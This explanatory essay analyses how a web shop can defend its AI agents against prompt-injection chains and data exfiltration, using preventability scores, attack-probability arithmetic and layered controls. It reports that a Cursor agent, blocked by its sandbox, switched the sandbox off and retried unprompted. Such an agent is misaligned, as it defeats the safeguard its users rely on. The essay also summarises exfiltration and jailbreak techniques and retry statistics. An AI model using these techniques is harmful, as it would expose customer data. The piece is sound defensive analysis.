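Approval can stop a harmful action if the person sees exactly what will happen and has time to think about it. Many approval prompts don't meet those conditions. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes Gal Weizman of Forever Security on the prompt asking developers whether to trust a project. Refusing makes the coding assistant unusable, Weizman said, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is one researcher's observation, not a measurement, but people are likely to respond this way when a prompt blocks their work.

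Weizman's team also tested Cursor, a coding assistant, with a web page that hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and one press of Enter approved it. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

Lan and colleagues doubt that people could usefully approve every web request. Doing so would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and users couldn't easily judge a request described as a connection test. Approval also can't protect data that have already left. Antipov mentions a flaw in Kiro, another product, that could let an attacker receive data before the user pressed the approval button.

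Approval works better for a few consequential actions, such as posting to a shared Slack channel or emailing someone for the first time. The shop's code, not the model, should write the approval prompt and show the real recipient and the full message. An employee has a good chance of noticing the problem if the prompt shows 300 customers' details in a reply to one enquiry, but not if it shows only "Send reply?"

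## Which stages are easiest to prevent

The web shop can't do everything at once. It could put a login on its tool servers, take secrets out of its system prompt, buy a filter for injected text or restrict where its agent sends email. The best choice for protecting customer records depends on how reliably the shop can block each stage of an attack and whether an attacker can succeed without that stage.

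### Four tests of preventability

A stage is easy to prevent if some control against it passes four tests:

1. Ordinary code enforces the control, so it works the same way whatever the model outputs.
2. The operator can apply it alone, without waiting for the model's developer or another supplier.
3. It costs little usefulness, so customers and staff can still do what the agent is for.
4. It cuts every route through the stage, so the attacker has no other way to get what the stage supplies.

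Operators can easily misjudge the fourth test. When Ayush Paul extracted a user's details from Claude's memories, the application already had a rule that stopped the model from putting private data into URLs it constructed itself. Willison explains that the rule still let the model open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's page offered links that led to more links, and the sequence the model followed encoded the data.

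The table applies the tests to the web shop, with one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly". It splits data exfiltration into reading the data and sending it out, because different controls apply to each.

| Stage | Enforced by code? | Operator alone? | Little usefulness lost? | Cuts every route? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a staff system without a login | Yes, by refusing requests without credentials | Yes | Yes, staff can log in | Partly, planted tickets still reach the staff agent | 3.5 |
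| Reading private data | Yes, by permission checks in the tools and database | Yes | Partly, staff sometimes need broad searches | Yes, every tool call passes the check | 3.5 |
| Sending data out | Yes, by limits on recipients and addresses | Partly, suppliers control some exits | Partly, some work needs outside contact | Partly, each exit needs its own rule | 2.5 |
| Extracting instructions and tool schemas | Partly, code can keep secrets out of the prompt | Yes | Partly, the model needs some of the rules | No, a model can translate or paraphrase | 2 |
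| Finding the agent | Partly, a private network hides staff systems | Partly, others run the public logs and scanners | Partly, customers have to find the chatbot | No, there are many public sources | 1.5 |
| Taking control by prompt injection | Partly, some designs fix the plan in advance | Partly, the developer trains the model | No, the strictest designs rule out useful tasks | No, attackers can reword their text | 1 |

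The two controls at the top, logins and permission checks, are much older than language models. A company that rents a finished assistant would score lower on the second test because it can't change the supplier's code. Salesforce's customers, for example, had to wait for Salesforce to repair its address filter.

A low score means that the shop can't count on stopping the attack at that stage. The stage is still worth defending, because newer models resist injection much better than older ones, and choosing a newer one takes little effort.

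### The arithmetic of a chain

If an attack needs several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that the attacker gets through a stage, given that they got through all the earlier ones. In *SynChain*'s (2026) experiments on agents that operate computers, success fell steeply as the chain got longer, which roughly fits this rule.

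An attacker who can repeat a stage has a better chance of getting through it. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with two independent routes, whose chances are a and b, fails only if both routes fail. The combined chance is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

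An invented example shows how these formulas affect the shop's choices. Suppose a developer has left a test endpoint running that may pass messages to the staff agent without a login. The endpoint returns only a confirmation, so an attacker has to make the agent email the customer records out. All the probabilities are made up, including the 0.4 chance that the endpoint is open, although Zhou and colleagues found a similar share of MCP servers open.

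| Step | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| The attacker finds the agent | 0.95 |
| The endpoint accepts messages without a login | 0.40 |
| At least one of 50 injection attempts works, at 0.05 each | 0.92 |
| The agent can email records to an outside address | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.28 |

If the shop switches to a model on which injections succeed half as often, each attempt works 2.5% of the time. Over 50 attempts the attacker still has a 72% chance of at least one success, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds falls only from 0.28 to about 0.22. If the shop instead checks its endpoints and reduces the chance that one is open to 0.02, the chance for the whole attack falls to about 0.014. Checking endpoints helps more because the attacker can keep retrying an injection, but resending a message doesn't get past a login.

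This comparison overstates the benefit of the login because it includes only one attack route. If the attacker can also plant instructions in a support ticket, and that route has a 0.2 chance of success from start to finish, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.28)(1 − 0.2), or about 0.42. Closing the endpoints lowers that only to about 0.21, because the ticket route doesn't use them.

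| Change | Endpoint route alone | With the planted ticket as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Halve the success rate of each injection | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Cut open endpoints from 0.4 to 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.21 |
| Cut the email channel from 0.8 to 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

Halving the injection rate helps more against the ticket, where the attacker gets only one attempt, so the chance of success halves to 0.1. Restricting the email tool helps most overall because both routes depend on it. A permission check on customer records would have a similar effect, since the attacker needs the records on either route. The shop should therefore look for steps that all the routes share. These are usually close to the data, while a login protects only one route.

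The invented 5% success rate per attempt is high for some current models and about right for others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against its sister model Luna, and warns that these aren't probabilities of a real breach. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 0.2% for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and the endpoint route's chance of success would fall from 0.28 to about 0.03. A very large improvement in the model can therefore reduce the risk about as much as requiring a login, as long as attackers don't find text that works much better than the benchmark's.

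### Where independence fails

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Published tests of Anthropic's models show that it overstates how much repetition helps an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat reports results for 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares these results and Schneier's figures with the formula's predictions.

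| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how reliably jailbreaks work, assumes that each harmful request has its own hidden success rate and that attempts are independent only given that rate. An average hides these differences. If half of all agents fall for 10% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 5%. But 50 attempts would then succeed against about half of the agents, instead of the 92% expected if every agent fell for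 5% of attempts.

In the shop example, that would lower the total for the endpoint route from 0.28 to 0.15. Halving the injection rate would then lower it only to 0.14, because the attacker almost always succeeds against a weak agent and never succeeds against a strong one. The shop therefore needs to know which kind of agent it has, and it can't learn that from an average for the model. VentureBeat reports that the same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

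When attackers learn from their failures, estimates that treat each attempt as independent can be too low. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models with single messages and with conversations that averaged about five messages. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of conversations succeeded. Five independent attempts at 2.7% each would have only about a 13% chance of at least one success, so building on earlier replies seems to have helped.

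The pattern doesn't hold for every model. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% to 16.2%, about what we would expect if attempts were independent, and attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations (30.9%) than in single messages (64.9%). Cisco also used different prompts for the two tests and sells security products, so the GPT-5.4 result only suggests that adaptation helps.

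Stages can depend on each other. A company that leaves an endpoint open may also be careless about its email tool, which would make the whole chain more likely to succeed than the product of two industry averages suggests. An early stage can also make a later one easier, for instance if the attacker uses an extracted prompt to write the injection. In both cases the stage probabilities can still be multiplied, but only if each one takes the earlier stages into account, which separate survey figures don't.

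The two routes in the example aren't fully independent either, because both depend on whether the shop's agent can email outsiders. Allowing for this lowers the total only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41. The ranking of the changes, which matters more than the exact totals, stays the same.

### Prevention, mitigation and remediation

Brodt and colleagues sorted 21 classes of defence by what they achieve. In their terms, prevention avoids a threat, mitigation makes successful exploitation less likely, and remediation reduces the damage after a compromise. They also rated each class's effect on usability and the maintenance it needs. The effect on usability is high if the defence restricts what the system can do and medium if it only adds steps or delays. Maintenance is high if the operator has to update the defence for new attacks and medium if only new features require an update. The table shows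 eleven of the classes.

| Defence | Type | Usability cost | Work to deploy | Work to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data, as in CaMeL | Prevention | High | High | Medium |
| Running actions in a sandbox | Prevention | High | High | Low |
| Policy rules on tools and conversations | Prevention or mitigation | Low to high | Medium | Medium |
| Plan-then-execute | Mitigation | Medium | Medium | Low |
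| Filters for injected text | Mitigation | Low | Low | High |
| Limiting tools to those each step needs | Mitigation | Medium | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Mitigation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring the agent's behaviour | Mitigation | Low | High | Medium |
| Detecting text that copies itself | Remediation | Low | Low | High |
| Marker strings | Remediation | Low | Low | Low |
| Resetting memory | Remediation | High | High | Low |

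Brodt and colleagues found several defences against injection and jailbreaking, but only three against command and control, three against lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. Of the 21 classes of defence, fifteen are mitigations and three are remediations. Only two are always prevention, though strict policy rules can be too. Brodt and colleagues conclude that all the prevention mechanisms greatly reduce usability.

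The conclusion about usability is a little too strong even by the researchers' own ratings, which put the burden of policy rules anywhere from low to high. A rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order doesn't burden honest customers at all. CaMeL's high rating also looks severe, given the moderate drop in completed tasks that its designers measured. The researchers rated each defence by judging how it works and did not measure how much people's work suffered.

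The list also leaves out logins, because Brodt and colleagues study only attacks that enter as text. A login counts as prevention under their definition, and on a staff system it reduces usability very little. The trade-off between strong prevention and usability therefore applies mainly to controls on what an agent does with text it has already read.

Their labels also depend on which event the operator wants to prevent. Limiting an agent's tools counts as mitigation because an attacker can still take control of the agent. But if the agent requests a customer's record on the attacker's instructions and the database denies the request, the theft has been prevented from the customer's point of view.

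The gap for reconnaissance exists partly because they use the term only for exploration after entry. The shop can at least limit what an attacker gains from that exploration by giving each agent only the tools and files it needs.

### Single choke points and layers of defence

Relying on one well-protected choke point is risky because a single control can fail, even though Hutchins and colleagues argued that blocking any phase of an attack defeats it. McKinsey protected most of Lilli's endpoints but missed 22, and Salesforce's address filter mishandled some unusual addresses. Akdag traced the support chatbot attack to a different design failure at each of its five stages. Fixing one of them might have stopped the attack, or the attacker might have found a way around the fix.

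Adding layers of defence lowers an attack's chance of success, because the attack has to get past all of them and the chances of passing each one multiply. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a travel assistant for holidays in Cornwall and protected it with written instructions and a filter on the topic of users' messages. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) reports that testers from the security company DeepKeep got around these defences by wrapping forbidden requests in travel questions. The agent inserted fake booking records, added a column to a database table and disclosed booking details of a supposed third party.

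Milliman then tried DeepKeep's firewall on users' messages. It blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. DeepKeep sells the product and ran the attacks, so an independent test might give a different result.

The value of such a firewall depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the model. Suppose the shop in the invented example gave its agent a firewall that missed 6% of attacks. If the firewall's mistakes were independent of the model's, each attempt would succeed 0.3% of the time (0.06 × 0.05), and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded would be 14% instead of 92%. But the adaptive attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues beat most classifiers more than 90% of the time. If the firewall let 90% of such attacks through, the chance would still be about 90%. An operator who doesn't know which case applies can't rely on the 14% figure.

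*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) presents seven layers of defence for public government chatbots. Patil estimates that attacks would be 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed against all seven layers than against one, even after an estimated correction for layers failing together. Patil points out that three layers depend on understanding language, so a message that sounds like an ordinary enquiry could pass all three.

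The simulation results are less impressive, with four of the layers together detecting 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios. Detection was 47% on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 70% on comparable scenarios that Patil wrote. All four layers judge messages or conversation patterns, and the simulation left out the layer that controls what each session may access.

Each added filter also turns away some honest users. Patil estimates false alarm rates of 0.5% to 3.5% for the layers that can raise them. If each layer could block a request by itself, the system would refuse 7.8% of legitimate requests. Patil reduces this to about 2.6% by having most layers raise a risk score, so that a request needs several warnings before the system blocks it. In the simulation, a similar rule cut the false alarm rate from 13.8% to 2.9%.

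The estimated false alarm rate for the access control layer is about 0%, because a correctly written deterministic check never rejects a valid permission. The shop can therefore require a login on its tool server, check permissions in the database and restrict the email tool's recipients without adding false alarms with each control, as it would with filters. It still has to set the rules correctly, since a badly written rule refuses the same honest requests every time.

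For the shop, this suggests relying on deterministic controls at the steps that all the attack routes share, and adding filters where they have few drawbacks. According to VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards reduced attack success after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This is a real improvement, but not enough for an operator to rely on such filters to protect customer records.

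### What to fix first

Some specialists would begin with ordinary application security. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, the co-founder of Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, argues that the model was only the interface to a compromised application. D'Angelo advises companies to look for endpoints that don't require a login, database commands built from field names, and records that anyone with the right identifier can open. Companies should also check system prompts and search settings.

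D'Angelo cautions that CodeWall didn't publish its exact requests in the Lilli case, so outsiders can confirm the type of attack but not every reported number. D'Angelo also cites McKinsey's statement to The Register that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data.

This position fits the scores well, since logins and permission checks pass nearly all the tests, but it is incomplete for an agent that reads strangers' text. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the agents were working for employees who had logged in and were entitled to the data. A company could satisfy every item on D'Angelo's list and still have the 0.2 given for the planted ticket in the invented example.

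Brodt and colleagues advise operators to assume that an attacker's text will get in and to limit what it can do next. David C warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether, and against filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword a request in endless ways.

That advice suits a support agent better than a general assistant, which needs broad access to be useful. The model's resistance to injection matters a great deal for a general assistant, and an operator who assumes injection will succeed might overlook a model on which it succeeds a tenth as often.

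Akamai also recommends trying to catch attackers earlier, while they are still probing. It has a commercial interest in this advice, since its firewall monitors for probing. Even so, its researcher Amit prioritizes checks in the back-end services and says the model is not a security boundary.

David C, who has no product to sell, also supports early detection and recommends logging failed tool calls. In the invented example, detection that cuts off repeated attempts reduces the risk more than halving the injection rate does. Suppose the shop notices one failed injection in ten and locks the attacker out for good. The chance that an injection ever succeeds then falls from 0.92 to about 0.34, and the total for the endpoint route falls from 0.28 to 0.10.

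The lockout has to last, though, and an anonymous visitor can often return with a new session and a new address. Customers also ask what a chatbot can do, so a rule that treats this question as probing would block them too. Detection doesn't help against someone who prepares an attack on a private copy of the product and sends one email.

Based on the scores, the web shop should first close endpoints that only staff need and put permission checks in the tools. These steps take little time and protect against every route that needs those tools. It should then limit outgoing email and web requests. Alerts for failed tool calls take little effort and can be added along the way. A filter for injected text is worth buying only after the rest is in place.

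### Agents that have to serve strangers

A public chatbot can't require a login, because its purpose is to help people who don't have accounts. The agent that strangers can reach most easily therefore lacks one of the two strongest controls. The shop can still apply the other, the permission check, without knowing who the visitor is.

Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a chatbot without such a check. A tester tried to get a client's public chatbot to break its rules, and every attempt failed. The tester then asked it for data, and it returned a hundred rows of sensitive customer records. Its developers had built it to fetch whatever a user requested from a database. Better resistance to injection would not have prevented the leak, because the tester didn't need an injection. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

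The first remedy is to limit the data each user can access. An anonymous visitor should see only what the shop would show to anyone, such as product details and delivery times. To see an order, the visitor can prove a connection to it without opening an account. The shop's backend could send a short-lived code to the email address on the order and unlock that order when the visitor enters the code.

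How the tool learns the visitor's identity matters as much as the check itself. If the order tool takes an email address from the model, an attacker can get the model to supply someone else's. The code should instead record the verified order in the session and have the tool read it from there, so that the model cannot request another customer's order.

The second remedy is to give the public agent no privileged tools. Patil describes a design in which each session receives a signed permission that lists the databases and functions it may use, and no conversation can extend the list. The design also separates sessions, so a successful attack on one doesn't affect the others. The shop can get much of the same benefit by running the public chatbot with its own database account, which can read the product catalogue and verified orders but can't search customers or change tables. Such an account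 would have prevented the new column in Milliman's database.

The third is to put checks in the back-end services. Amit advises treating every argument an agent passes to a tool as untrusted input. The refund service, for example, should check each request against the shop's records, as the booking service in Amit's example should have done, and send the money only to the card that paid for the order. An attacker who completely controls the chatbot could then do little more than refund real customers. Even that could be expensive on a large scale, so the service also needs a daily cap on automatic refunds.

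These measures make the chatbot less convenient. A customer who has lost access to an old email address will need a person's help, and the chatbot can't answer broad questions about past purchases until the visitor has verified them. The shop could instead offer those functions after a login and keep the anonymous chatbot for simpler questions.

Permission checks also don't control what the chatbot promises. Milliman notes that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had invented, although no one had attacked the system. An anonymous visitor who gets the shop's chatbot to make a false promise may cause a similar dispute, even if the refund service never pays out.
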